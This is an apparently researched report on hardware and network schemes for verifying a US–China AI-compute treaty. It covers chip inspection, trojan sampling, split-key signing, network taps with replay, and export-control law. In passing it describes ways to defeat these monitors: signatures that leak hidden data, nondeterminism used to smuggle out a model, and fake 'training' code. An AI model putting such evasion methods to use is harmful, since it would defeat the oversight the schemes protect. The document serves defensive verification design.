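Inspecting a chip with an electron microscope destroys it, so no chip inspected this way can go into a server. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a way to inspect a chip without destroying it, developed by the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang. He shines infrared light into the back of a chip that is already on its circuit board. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nm, so the light reaches the lowest metal layer and reflects into a camera. An ordinary digital camera works with its infrared filter removed.

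The method cannot show individual gates, because each pixel in Huang's sharpest image covers about 1.1 micrometres and a logic gate in a 28 nm process is roughly 0.8 micrometres tall. The images show memories, analogue blocks and the general texture of the logic. An inspector could therefore notice an extra processor, a larger memory or a completely different chip, but not two swapped cells or a change in doping.

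Huang proposes combining the images with a self-test that condenses some of the chip's internal state into a checksum. A trojan that disturbed the result would need extra circuitry to fake the correct checksum, and the more state the test covered, the larger that circuitry would have to be. By Huang's rough calculation, a few bits of state would be enough to force a visible change on a 28 nm chip. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this on a real trojan. A dormant trojan might not need to fake anything, because the self-test might never trigger it.

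IRIS also requires a package that leaves the back of the silicon exposed. The tamper-proof enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose would cover the back, so inspectors would have to photograph the chip before it is sealed inside. They could still photograph every chip, which would be impossible with a destructive method.

Huang has since designed a security chip for this kind of inspection. bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x* describes the chip, which has five open RISC-V cores and is made by the Taiwanese company TSMC on a 22 nm process. Its package exposes the back of the silicon. The RTL of everything that computes on data is public, so an inspector can work out which blocks should appear in an infrared image.

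Several parts remain closed, including the framework for the internal data bus, the USB circuits, the clock generator and the voltage regulators. Huang argues that these parts act as wires, so a tester can check that the data coming out matches the data going in, but concedes that such checks cannot rule out a back door.

Huang could afford the 22 nm process for the Baochip-1x only by placing its open cores in unused space on a chip that another company, Crossbar, was already developing. Crossbar's version runs on a proprietary Arm core, and the Baochip-1x is the same silicon with a different processor switched on. An infrared image could show the Arm core but not prove that it was inactive. When someone on Hacker News asked how a buyer could know that a Baochip was genuine, Huang answered that IRIS was imperfect but the best verification available until more fabs published their design kits.

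### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors could also watch the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing a representative of each major bloc at every production site, alongside cameras and strict access controls. Some machines might be locked so that they can't produce a different design without a representative's approval. Every chip would go in tamper-evident packaging to a randomly chosen site, where someone other than the manufacturer would test it. To insert a trojan undetected, an attacker would have to defeat several of these measures at once.

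As a last check, Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in a thousand thoroughly, with detailed images of at least some of them. Let *p* be the fraction of chips that inspectors examine and *d* the probability that one examination reveals a trojan. If *n* chips contain the trojan, the probability of catching at least one is:

    P = 1 − (1 − p·d)^n

Each altered chip escapes detection with probability 1 − p·d, and all *n* escape with probability (1 − p·d)ⁿ. Inspectors therefore catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p·d)ⁿ. In a footnote, Aarne and Petrie give this formula with *d* = 1 but call it the probability that inspectors sample none of the altered chips, when it is the probability that they sample at least one. Their figure of a 63% chance of detection for 1,000 chips is correct.

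| Altered chips | Chance of detection if every examination works (*d* = 1) | Chance if half work (*d* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 4,600 | 99% | 90% |

These figures assume that inspectors examine one chip in a thousand. The second column is realistic for some attacks, because the 2023 method found only half of the replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. For cells that look identical, *d* is close to 0, so a larger sample hardly helps.

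Sampling works best against a change in the masks, because it would affect every chip made with them. Inspectors would need to examine only a few chips, provided their method could detect the change. But a fab could make a second set of masks and use it for only one wafer. A 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 4,000 chips measuring 4 millimetres on each side. If all of them entered the supply, inspectors would have about a 98% chance of catching at least one. The fab could lower that chance by releasing only 100 and secretly destroying the rest. To prevent this, inspectors would have to account for every wafer and every rejected chip.

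The protection this gives depends on what the cheater wants to do. Hiding a large training run would probably require thousands of altered chips, but Aarne and Petrie point out that a single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the controlled system. Inspectors would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of examining that device. To have an even chance of catching it with a destructive method, they would have to destroy half the chips.

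Aarne and Petrie also want chips assigned to customers at random, so that an attacker cannot direct an altered one to a chosen buyer. Random assignment helps less if one government influences both the fab and the data centres it supplies. Any data centre that received the altered chip would then be under that government's influence, and its operator might be able to find the chip by sending the secret trigger to each one in turn.

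Imaging even a small sample of the chips could take a lot of microscope time. Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours to image slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At that speed, imaging a chip 4 millimetres on each side would take about 25 days. If the governments installed a million verification chips and imaged one in a thousand completely, they would need almost 70 microscopes running for a year.

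Scan time depends heavily on the settings. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives times from about two minutes to 31 days for a 130 nm chip measuring 1.5 millimetres on each side. Inspectors could scan most of a sampled chip at coarse settings and use fine settings only for the circuits that handle keys and privileges.

### Older processes and open design kits

Both countries have fabs for the older processes that suit a chip like Earl Grey. SMIC in China makes chips at 28 nm and above, and SkyWater in Minnesota offers 90 and 130 nm.

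Cells in older libraries are generally easier to tell apart. Dorschel and colleagues found average scores between 0.63 and 0.65 at 90, 65 and 40 nm, compared with 0.5 at 28 nm. But the process generation alone is a poor guide, because the 90 nm library contains a pair of identical cells and the 65 nm library does not. The governments would do better to test each library than to agree on a process generation.

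In the 2023 experiment, the microscope covered about 41,000 cells an hour on the 28 nm chip but only 13,000 on the 90 nm chip, because cells made on the older process take up more space. With an older process, inspectors would miss fewer changes but spend more time imaging. That is probably a good trade for a chip that has to stay trustworthy for years.

Older processes are also the only ones with well-established open process design kits, which let anyone see the fab's cells down to the transistors without signing a confidentiality agreement. Google worked with the American companies SkyWater and GlobalFoundries to publish kits, and the German institute IHP has published one. According to an earlier bunnie studios post on security chips, the Google programme then covered only processes from 90 to 180 nm.

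An open kit would remove the main obstacle to checking the layout. Both governments could recreate the layout from the RTL with the same tools and settings, then publish it as the reference for microscope images. They could also find look-alike cells directly from the kit. Dorschel and colleagues say their scoring method works on via positions from design files as well as from images. The fab could still depart from its published kit, so someone would have to inspect the chips.

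For each country to make the chip at home, the plan needs open process design kits from fabs in both, because legal restrictions limit each side's use of the other's fabs. No open kit from a Chinese fab is yet as well established as the American and German ones. Until one is, American inspectors would depend on a Chinese fab to share confidential files, perhaps in a supervised room.

Memory and analogue circuits would still be difficult, because an open kit may not include flash memory or a well-tested noise source. Huang estimates that open chip-making may take more than a decade to produce commercially competitive chips. Two governments could move sooner, because a treaty chip can be larger, slower and more expensive than commercial chips.

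### Loading the keys

Inspecting the silicon does not protect against a copied private key. Copying leaves no mark on the chip, so *d* in the sampling formula is 0. Rekhi and colleagues treat provisioning as a stage at which nobody can insert a hardware trojan, but someone who has the key does not need a trojan.

Generating the key inside the chip would not help if a fab had weakened the noise source in the way Becker and colleagues described, so that each key depended on only 32 unpredictable bits. Without anyone in the provisioning room, the fab could take the public key from the chip's certificate, generate the roughly four billion possible private keys, and find the one that matched.

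The governments could protect against this by each contributing a secret random number during provisioning. The chip would hash both numbers together with its own noise and derive its root secret from the result:

    RootSecret = Hash(ChipNoise, AmericanNumber, ChineseNumber)

Even if either government could predict the chip's noise completely, it could not calculate the secret without the other's number. Each government would therefore have to protect only its own number and could erase it afterwards. They would also record the chip's public key together and both sign its certificate.

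This arrangement still depends on the chip and on how the numbers are loaded into it. The provisioning code would have to mix in both numbers, which auditors could check in the source, and the silicon would have to run that code as written. The American number would also have to enter a Chinese-made chip without passing through Chinese equipment that could record it. American staff would need to bring their own loading machine, which Chinese staff would want to inspect before connecting it to the chip.

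## Using two chips, or none that both sides must trust

Factory inspection leaves each government with some doubt about the other's chip, so the two sides could use a redundant arrangement. Each bloc makes its own verification chip to a shared specification, both chips process the same data, and a report counts only if the two chips agree. Aarne and Petrie think this would work best with just two blocs, each made up of members that trust one another. Each government then has to trust only the chip its own side made.

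### One round with two chips

Suppose the AI server in the Chinese data centre has an American-made chip and a Chinese-made chip beside it. Aarne and Petrie leave the technical details open, but a round could go like this:

1. The American agency sends a nonce, and both chips receive it.
2. Both chips receive a copy of the same data from the AI server, in the same order.
3. Each chip runs the agreed firmware and writes a report, such as a statement that a training run stayed below the agreed limit.
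4. Each chip signs its report and the nonce with its own key.
5. A comparator, a simple circuit between the chips and the outside world, compares the two texts bit by bit. If they match, it releases one text with both signatures. If they differ, it releases nothing, and in Aarne and Petrie's version the device locks down.
6. The agency checks each signature against the public key of the chip that made it.

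Honest chips must always produce the same text, so the report could not include, for example, a time from each chip's own clock. The comparator cannot compare the signatures, because the two chips have different keys.

A rigged Chinese chip could no longer forge a report alone, because the American chip would not sign the same false text. A stolen copy of the Chinese chip's private key would not be enough either, which matters because a microscope cannot detect that a key has been copied. But both chips depend on the data that reaches them. If the operator tampered with the cable so that both chips received only harmless traffic, both would sign the same false report.

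### What matching outputs do not prevent

Both chips read the server's data, so China would have to let an American-made chip see it. The comparator stops that chip from adding text to a report, but a trojan in the chip might leak data another way. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a trojan could transmit by radio, sound or light. A rigged chip could also hide data in its signatures by trying different values of ECDSA's one-time number until eight bits of the signature matched eight bits of a secret. This would take about 256 attempts, and the result would look like any other valid signature.

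Either chip can also cause a false mismatch by giving a wrong answer. If a mismatch locks the device, the American chip's maker could shut down a Chinese server at will. If the chips only report, the server keeps running, but the agency receives nothing and China looks guilty. Investigators might struggle to assign blame, because a stray particle that flips a bit also causes a mismatch. The two governments could agree in advance how many mismatches to tolerate before inspectors remove and examine both chips.

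A third chip could break ties. Mavroudis and colleagues cite the Boeing 777's flight computer, which runs the same calculations on three processors and takes a majority vote. With American, Chinese and third-country chips, however, any two could outvote the other, so each government would have to trust the third country not to side with its rival.

A corrupted comparator could not forge a report, because the agency checks both signatures itself. It could still let a rigged chip send out extra messages, or fake a mismatch. If it also controlled the lock on the AI chip, it could open the lock without the two chips' agreement. Aarne and Petrie therefore want the comparator inside a secure enclosure that both sides trust, perhaps one enclosure inside another, each from a different bloc. Scher and Thiergart expect the main difficulties of such devices to be the secure processor and the tamper-proof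 enclosure. A second processor helps only with the processor problem, so the enclosure problem remains unsolved.

The extra hardware might be affordable. Aarne and Petrie give an example in which security costs rise from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price. Other countries could also rely on the device if they believed the two blocs would not collude.

Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc make the devices that guard the other's AI chips. This could work for enclosures, since each bloc would want to build one that its rival could not open. They reject the idea for the processor, because the maker could hide a flaw that let it restrict the rival's computing.

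### Splitting one key between two chips

Cryptography can let two chips share a key without either ever holding all of it. Mavroudis and colleagues built a device called Myst that splits keys this way among groups of chips. The keys stay secret as long as at least one chip in each group is uncompromised, even if nobody can tell which one.

Myst uses Schnorr signatures, which work on the same elliptic curves as ECDSA. A Schnorr signer only adds and multiplies secret numbers, so two chips can each compute part of the signature. ECDSA and SM2 both divide by a secret number, and splitting that step between chips requires a more complicated protocol.

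To create a key, the American chip picks a secret number *a* and the Chinese chip picks *c*. Each multiplies its number by the fixed point *G* to get a public point:

    A = a·G          C = c·G          public key:  Y = A + C

The full private key is *a* + *c*, which neither chip calculates. Before the chips reveal their points, they exchange hashes of them, which commits each chip to its point before it receives the other's. Without this step, the Chinese chip could wait for *A*, choose a number *z*, and announce C = z·G − A. The public key would then be z·G, and the Chinese chip would hold the whole private key, *z*.

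To sign a report, each chip picks a new secret number, *r₁* for the American chip and *r₂* for the Chinese one. The rest of the calculation, leaving out a counter that Myst also hashes, is:

    R  = r₁·G + r₂·G
    e  = Hash(R, report)
    s₁ = r₁ − e·a  mod n          (American chip)
    s₂ = r₂ − e·c  mod n          (Chinese chip)
    s  = s₁ + s₂   mod n

The signature is the pair *s* and *e*. The agency calculates s·G + e·Y, which equals *R* if both chips signed correctly. It then hashes the result with the report and checks that the hash equals *e*.

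As an example with small numbers, let *n* = 101, *a* = 23 and *c* = 58. For this signature, the chips pick *r₁* = 40 and *r₂* = 77, and the hash is 9.

| Step | American chip | Chinese chip | Sum, mod 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret number for this signature | 40 | 77 | 16 |
| Share of the signature | 40 − 9·23 = 35 | 77 − 9·58 = 60 | 95 |

The agency calculates 95·G + 9·Y and gets 16·G, which is *R*, so the signature is valid. The whole private key is 81, but that number never appears in either chip. Anyone could find it by trial in this small example, but a real *n* has 78 digits, which makes trying every key impractical.

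If the chips sign different reports, they use different values of *e* and the combined signature fails. The signature scheme therefore protects against forgery as a comparator would. However, a Myst chip signs whatever an authorised computer sends it. In a treaty device, each chip would have to compute the report itself and sign only that report.

For reports alone, the agency could get much the same protection by requiring two ordinary signatures. A split key is more useful for decryption, because neither chip can unlock the data by itself. Harack and colleagues describe a related use of two keys, in which the hardware encrypts a newly trained model under one key from each government. Neither government can read the model while it is being checked in a neutral data centre. Once the model passes, the verifier gives the prover its key but never sees the model. The prover has a strong reason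 to cooperate, because it cannot use the model it paid to train until it receives that key.

### The prototype and its costs

The Myst prototype has 120 smart cards on one circuit board, in 40 groups of three. Each group combines cards from different manufacturers.

| Operation | Time | Cost of adding chips |
|---|---|---|
| Decryption | 119 milliseconds | Less than 0.8%, in groups of up to ten |
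| Signing | About 517 milliseconds | None; the time stays constant |
| Key generation | Depends on group size | 303 milliseconds more for three chips than for one |

The signing time excludes 169 milliseconds of preparation that the chips did in advance. The whole board could perform 77 signatures or 315 decryptions a second. Signing was slow mainly because the cards had to do some of the arithmetic on their general-purpose processors. A verification chip that reported once a minute could easily spare half a second.

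The designers of such a device must also decide how many chips have to take part. Adding chips could make the key harder to steal, or keep the device working when one chip does not take part.

| Chips required to sign | Rigged chips that can pool their secrets without learning the key | Chips that can refuse without stopping the device |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 2 | 0 |

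Mavroudis and colleagues required every chip in a group to take part, since a chip that doesn't is easier to notice and replace than one that leaks. That reasoning is weaker between rival governments, because a chip's failure to take part could be an attack.

Two governments should not copy Myst's signing protocol exactly. Its security proof covers only a constant number of signing requests. Cryptographers have since found ways to forge signatures in similar schemes when an attacker can keep many half-finished signatures open at once. Myst prepares the random points for thousands of signatures in advance, which could let an attacker do this. A safer version would have the chips agree on the report first, then commit to their random points before revealing them. This would require an extra exchange of messages, and the chips could prepare less in advance.

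### Random numbers

Comparing two chips' outputs cannot test their random number generators, because honest chips should produce different numbers. Instead, the chips can combine their numbers, usually with XOR, in which each bit of the result is 1 if the two input bits differ. If one chip's number is truly random, the result is too, as long as the other chip had no access to that number when it generated its own.

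The order in which the chips announce their numbers therefore matters. If the American chip announces 1011 first, the Chinese chip can force the result to be 0000 by announcing 1011 as well. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a coin-flip protocol that prevents this. Both devices commit to their numbers before either reveals its own, and then they combine them. They can prepare numbers in bulk and use them in a fixed order, so the protocol causes no delay.

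The chip that reveals second gets the result first, so it could still be programmed to fake a breakdown when the number is unfavorable. It could block some results this way but not choose one, so the governments would have to count each breakdown as a fault.

Splitting the key between two chips also limits the damage from a bad noise source. Predictable noise would expose the whole private key if one chip held it, but with two chips it exposes only the faulty chip's share. If the chips also commit to their random points, a rigged chip can no longer manipulate the signature to carry hidden data.

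### One OpenTitan code base or two designs

Two chips help only if they do not fail in the same way. Mavroudis and colleagues warn that Myst's security is no longer guaranteed if the code on all the chips contains errors, and that Myst protects only against attacks during manufacture if a single design house supplies every chip. The same limit would apply if an American and a Chinese factory made the same OpenTitan design. An attacker could use one bug in the boot code to compromise both chips, and the comparator would detect no difference between them.

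To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose each chip has a 1% chance of an exploitable flaw from its own manufacture, and each design has a 1% chance of containing one.

| Arrangement | Chance that an attacker can defeat it |
|---|---|
| One chip | 1.99% |
| Two chips from one design | 1.01% |
| Two chips from independent designs | 0.04% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever design flaws are about as likely as manufacturing flaws. Adding a second chip from the same design removes most of the manufacturing risk but leaves the design risk unchanged.

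Independent designs need two audits. Each government would check its own chip for any weakness and the other's mainly for leaks. The shared specification would have to settle every detail of the output, or chips that nobody had tampered with would produce different outputs. Separate teams also tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, so the benefit of using two designs would be smaller than the table suggests.

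One compromise is for the two chips to share the parts with the best evidence behind them and have separate versions of the rest. Both could use Ibex, whose formal proof covers most of its behaviour. The boot firmware is better suited to separate versions, because it is short and reviewers have found bugs in it. A Chinese version with ShangMi algorithms would have different circuits for hashing and key derivation anyway.

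### Taps, hashes and replay

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) recommends giving very low priority to processors that two rival states would both trust. Nuclear arms control offers some support for this view. According to the overview, researchers there spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

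The overview proposes to watch the cables instead. Network taps, devices that copy passing data, sit on every link between a group of AI servers and the outside world. If the servers are in China, the scheme works as follows:

1. American-made taps hash the traffic in batches and send only the hashes out of the building. The Chinese operator keeps the traffic itself.
2. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the taps send. The operator recalculates the hashes and confirms that nothing else is leaving.
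3. The operator's equipment converts the light to an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at times of its own choosing. This removes messages hidden in the timing or the light. A second splitter lets the American side check that its hashes were not altered on the way.
4. Later, the American agency picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link.
5. The operator puts the matching traffic, the AI model and its settings into a sealed evaluation environment inside the data centre. If the operator has changed anything in the traffic, the hash will not match.
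6. Three separate computers, trusted respectively by China, the United States and a third party, rerun the computation and check it against the agreed rules.
7. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both governments see exactly what it contains. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

The only equipment both sides must trust is analogue. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. Other parts let light through in only one direction or block radio signals.

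Random sampling works better here than it does for chips, because checking a record doesn't destroy it. If 3,000 checks find no problem, the agency can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false, however large the data centre is. Storage is also affordable. In a deliberately pessimistic estimate, Cankaya and colleagues found that a year of traffic from 100,000 AI chips would fill about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of a data centre that size.

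The hashes could leak information if each covered too little text. A language model writes in tokens, or word fragments, from a list of around 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the agency could hash every possible message in advance and read the operator's traffic. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many network packets together.

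Exact replay is harder because AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so a repeated computation can give a slightly different answer. If the evaluation allows for such differences, the operator can hide data in them. For a cluster of 200,000 AI chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst case of about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They point to recent software, including DeepSeek's, that gives identical results under fixed conditions. A commenter on the overview accepted that this could work for running finished models but argued that training was much harder to repeat exactly. The commenter also warned that a cheater could hide among false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them.

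Replay can also succeed when the original claim is false. Baker and colleagues describe an operator who submits "training" code that only copies a finished model out of the supposed training data. Rerunning the code would reproduce the model perfectly, even though no training took place. They suggest checking that the code is structured like real training, but list such tests among the problems that still need research.

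So far, the scheme exists only on paper. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration of the gateway, the device that contains the taps, in a few months. Myst already has a working prototype, but it only signs, decrypts and generates random numbers and keys, and does not monitor AI.

### Where a trusted digital chip is still necessary

The American agency must still trust its own taps, which might spend years inside a Chinese building. In the overview's design, each tap signs its hashes to prove they are genuine. Signing requires a protected key and some assurance about the logic the tap runs, which a root of trust such as an American-made OpenTitan chip could provide. China would not have to trust the chip to keep secrets, because the splitters would show everything the chip sent, but China would still need to block radio and other hidden channels.

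The evaluation environment needs more protection because the verifier's computer handles the operator's models and customer data there, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. Fast AI chips are too complex to trust, so the overview proposes pairing each one with a small, trusted controller. The controller gives the AI chip the inputs but not the operator's claimed result, then compares that result with the chip's output. A rigged AI chip cannot fake a match if it does not know the expected answer. The controller might have to be a custom FPGA design. The overview cites TrustGuard as a precedent, a research project whose prototype checker took only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

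Baker and colleagues would divide control of a similar facility differently, with the verifier supplying and securing the computers and the prover controlling the room around them, including all communication and everyone who leaves. Harack and colleagues prefer a neutral data centre that the governments build and guard together. They suggest recording network traffic as well as using the security features already built into AI chips, so that the two checks would depend on different roots of trust.

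Physical monitoring depends on digital chips too. A hidden cable around the taps would defeat the scheme, so cameras and radio sensors are needed to detect one, and those devices contain processors. Each side could install its own sensors and limit them to sending an alarm. But the overview lists as an open question how to send a secure alarm when the two sides' processors disagree.

Finally, taps and replay can reveal a forbidden computation only after it has happened. If the governments want to stop AI chips from doing such work, they need a device that can block it as it runs. The verifier must trust that device to block forbidden work, and the prover must trust it not to block anything else.

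## Export controls and procurement bans on both sides

Every arrangement described so far requires American and Chinese engineers to exchange source code, layout files, sample chips or test reports. Both countries restrict such exchanges by law, and both limit which foreign chips their own agencies can buy. American export law favours open designs because it does not cover most published material. But it can restrict whatever a team keeps private, including most of the material needed to turn OpenTitan's source code into a chip.

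### Published files and private help

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the main American export rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, make or use a product. Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

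Published material is outside these rules. According to *The EAR and Open Source Software*, a legal guide from the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public with no restrictions on passing it on. The guide's examples include specifications, software and hardware design files, so the RISC-V specification and OpenTitan's repository both qualify. A Chinese company can therefore download either one without an American licence, even if the company is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive anything the EAR covers. The Linux Foundation adds that European Union export rules treat public technology similarly, which helps a project whose chips a German laboratory tests.

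Private help, however, is subject to export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) explains that BIS dropped its separate restrictions on technical assistance with encryption that year because its controls on technology already covered such assistance. An engineer who describes an unpublished technique to someone abroad on a video call is exporting it, just as if the engineer had sent a document. According to the Linux Foundation's *US Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, releasing technology inside the United States to someone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident also counts as an export.

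Americans can still share much ordinary chip knowledge with most Chinese companies without a licence. The Entity List is the bigger obstacle, because it includes some of the most obvious partners. In December 2022, the Commerce Department added the Institute of Computing Technology, the part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that developed the XiangShan processor. An American engineer can read XiangShan's public code and comment on it publicly, but would need a licence to send the institute an unpublished technique.

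BIS made a partial exception for standards work in 2022 and widened it in 2024. The exception lets Americans share certain less sensitive technology, including some related to encryption, with companies on the Entity List while developing a standard they intend to publish. A shared specification for the verification chip might qualify. The chip's RTL probably would not, because it is a product design rather than a standard.

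The simplest way to avoid export licensing is to work in public from the start. The Linux Foundation's guide says that material intended for publication is also not ordinarily subject to the export rules, but a team that shared private drafts and never published them would have trouble relying on this. Publication also requires the owner's consent, so neither lowRISC nor the two governments can publish a fab's cell library or Nuvoton's noise source on their own. A classified inspection method stays controlled until the government that owns it declassifies it.

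### Cryptographic code and cryptographic chips

Encryption has its own export rules, so a public repository of cryptographic RTL needs a separate check. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* explains that a project publishing non-standard cryptography may have to email BIS and the NSA the code or a link to it, and send an update if either changes. An algorithm is broadly "non-standard" if no recognised standards body has adopted it and it hasn't been published. Until 2021, the rules required these emails for standard algorithms too.

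OpenTitan's code should need no notice. Its algorithms for signatures, hashing and encryption are published standards. No recognised standards body has adopted PRINCE, the cipher that scrambles the chip's memories, but its designers published it in 2012. Code for the ShangMi algorithms should need no notice either, because they are international standards. RTL is code that describes a circuit, so it is arguably either software or technology. The distinction makes little difference here, because the rules exclude both published technology and public encryption software built on published algorithms.

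The exemption does not cover manufactured chips, because a physical object cannot be published. A chip that encrypts data can therefore fall under the encryption controls even if all of its RTL is public. Companies can usually export ordinary encryption chips under a licence exception after submitting them to BIS for a 30-day review, but they cannot use the exception to export to organisations on the Entity List.

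A chip that only signed reports might avoid the encryption controls, which exclude products that use cryptography only for authentication and digital signatures. Earl Grey would not qualify as it stands, because its firmware can use the chip's AES circuit to encrypt data. The two governments could remove this function or permanently disable it.

### Design software and Chinese fabs

Most companies use software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens to turn RTL into a chip layout. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department told these suppliers that they needed licences to sell design software to China, then withdrew the requirement in early July. A joint project could therefore lose access to its design tools for a few weeks.

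A supplier can also export by sending a software key, the code that lets a customer run a program, without sending new software. The Bureau of Industry and Security clarified its controls on these keys in December 2024. A Chinese team that already had design software installed might still need a key from an American company to use it. Open-source design tools would avoid this problem, but they are better established for older manufacturing processes than for newer ones.

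SMIC, the Chinese fab most likely to make a Chinese version of the chip, is on the Entity List. BIS presumes it will deny a licence to send SMIC anything subject to the EAR, according to Holland & Knight (2024). BIS makes an exception for items used in production on 200-millimetre wafers, which it reviews case by case. SMIC could download OpenTitan's RTL freely, but an American company would need a licence to send it an unpublished layout, a test program or advice on fixing a faulty batch.

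The exception gives the governments another reason, besides easier inspection, to choose an older process. Fabs generally use 200-millimetre wafers for processes of about 90 nanometres and above, and 300-millimetre wafers for 28 nanometres. A chip made on an older process would be larger and slower, but BIS would at least consider the licence application on its merits.

Other Chinese fabs may face fewer restrictions. The December 2024 controls included a licence exception for limited exports to less advanced fabs under strict conditions, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

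### The dispute over RISC-V

RISC-V started in 2010 at the University of California, Berkeley. Its governing body was registered in Delaware, and its members included Huawei and other Chinese companies. In late 2019, as tension between the United States and China grew, the body decided to move to Switzerland. It said it wanted universities, governments and companies outside the United States to be able to use and develop the technology. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, a report from a Washington think tank, adds that the move was meant to avoid possible breaches of American sanctions against Chinese members. The published specification was already free to use, so the move mainly protected the organisation and its meetings from future American restrictions.

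In October 2023, several members of Congress called for restrictions on RISC-V. Marco Rubio, then a senator, accused China of developing open chip designs to evade American sanctions. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted to require Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. The following month, 18 lawmakers from both parties wrote to the Commerce Department to ask what it planned to do. In April 2024, the department said it was reviewing the national security implications.

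No outcome of that review has surfaced, and the official summary of Commerce's large November 2026 export rule does not mention RISC-V. Congress is still interested in restricting Chinese access to chips. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that there was growing agreement on limiting chip exports, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt* (2026). But that debate followed a spy scandal at Nvidia and concerned sales of advanced AI chips.

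Supporters of restrictions argue that American work on RISC-V speeds up China's chip industry. CSIS reports their concern that Chinese companies will use RISC-V to get around export controls, perhaps eventually in high-performance chips, much as open-source software helped ByteDance and Tencent grow. Serge Leef, who worked on microelectronics at DARPA, the American military's research agency, thought RISC-V could save China "20 years of engineering".

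CSIS replies that the standard contains no sensitive designs. Companies compete on their own processors, and they can help write the standard without revealing how those processors work. Washington also cannot stop a Swiss body from publishing a specification. It could stop American companies from taking part, but CSIS expects that Chinese companies would keep developing RISC-V while the Americans lost their influence over it. CSIS counts 12 Chinese and nine American organisations among the 24 in the body's highest membership tier.

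This is a good defence of the instruction set, but it only partly covers OpenTitan. OpenTitan publishes a working implementation, whereas CSIS expects companies to keep their implementations private. OpenTitan's includes protections against power analysis and fault injection that chip makers often treat as trade secrets. Leef's point about saved engineering therefore applies more directly to OpenTitan than to the RISC-V specification.

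China's gain would still be modest. OpenTitan's slow core would not help it build a fast AI chip, and China already publishes much faster cores. An American intelligence agency might object that OpenTitan helps China make devices that are harder to break into, but the files have been public for years, and restricting cooperation now would not remove them from Chinese computers. McCaul's licensing proposal would do more damage to a shared verification chip than to China's general use of RISC-V, because it would target cooperation between engineers from the two countries.

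### The November 2026 rule

BIS's new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Most of it concerns AI computing that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Anyone sending advanced AI chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), or about the same as 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

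The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes a narrower change for chip designers and fabs that builds on a January 2025 rule. Because a fab cannot easily tell what a customer's chip is for, BIS told fabs to presume that a logic chip made with a 16 or 14 nm process, or a newer one, was an AI chip for data centres and needed a licence. The presumption can apply to a fab in Taiwan or South Korea because American rules cover some foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

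ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* lists three ways in which a fab could overcome the presumption under the January 2025 rule:

- The chip's designer was on a list that BIS had approved, or had authorised status.
- The fab had the chip packaged outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attested to what the chip could do.
- An approved packaging company packaged it and made similar attestations.

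The attestations let packaging companies clear small chips, for example by showing that a chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, the basic limit, according to 이 (2026) in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in South Korea's Electronic Times. The November rule bars designers from the last two routes if they are based, or have a parent company, in China, Russia or another country of concern. It also bars designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through subsidiaries there.

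A Chinese designer can now use only the first route. BIS's list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD and Apple but no company from mainland China, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). A security chip has far fewer than 30 billion transistors, but the fab can no longer clear a Chinese customer's design on that basis.

| Chinese-designed security chip made by TSMC | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
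|---|---|---|
| 16 or 14 nm process, or newer | The fab or packaging company could show that it was not an AI chip | Presumed to be an AI chip, so it needs a licence unless an exception applies |
| 28 or 40 nm process | Outside the presumption | Still outside the presumption |

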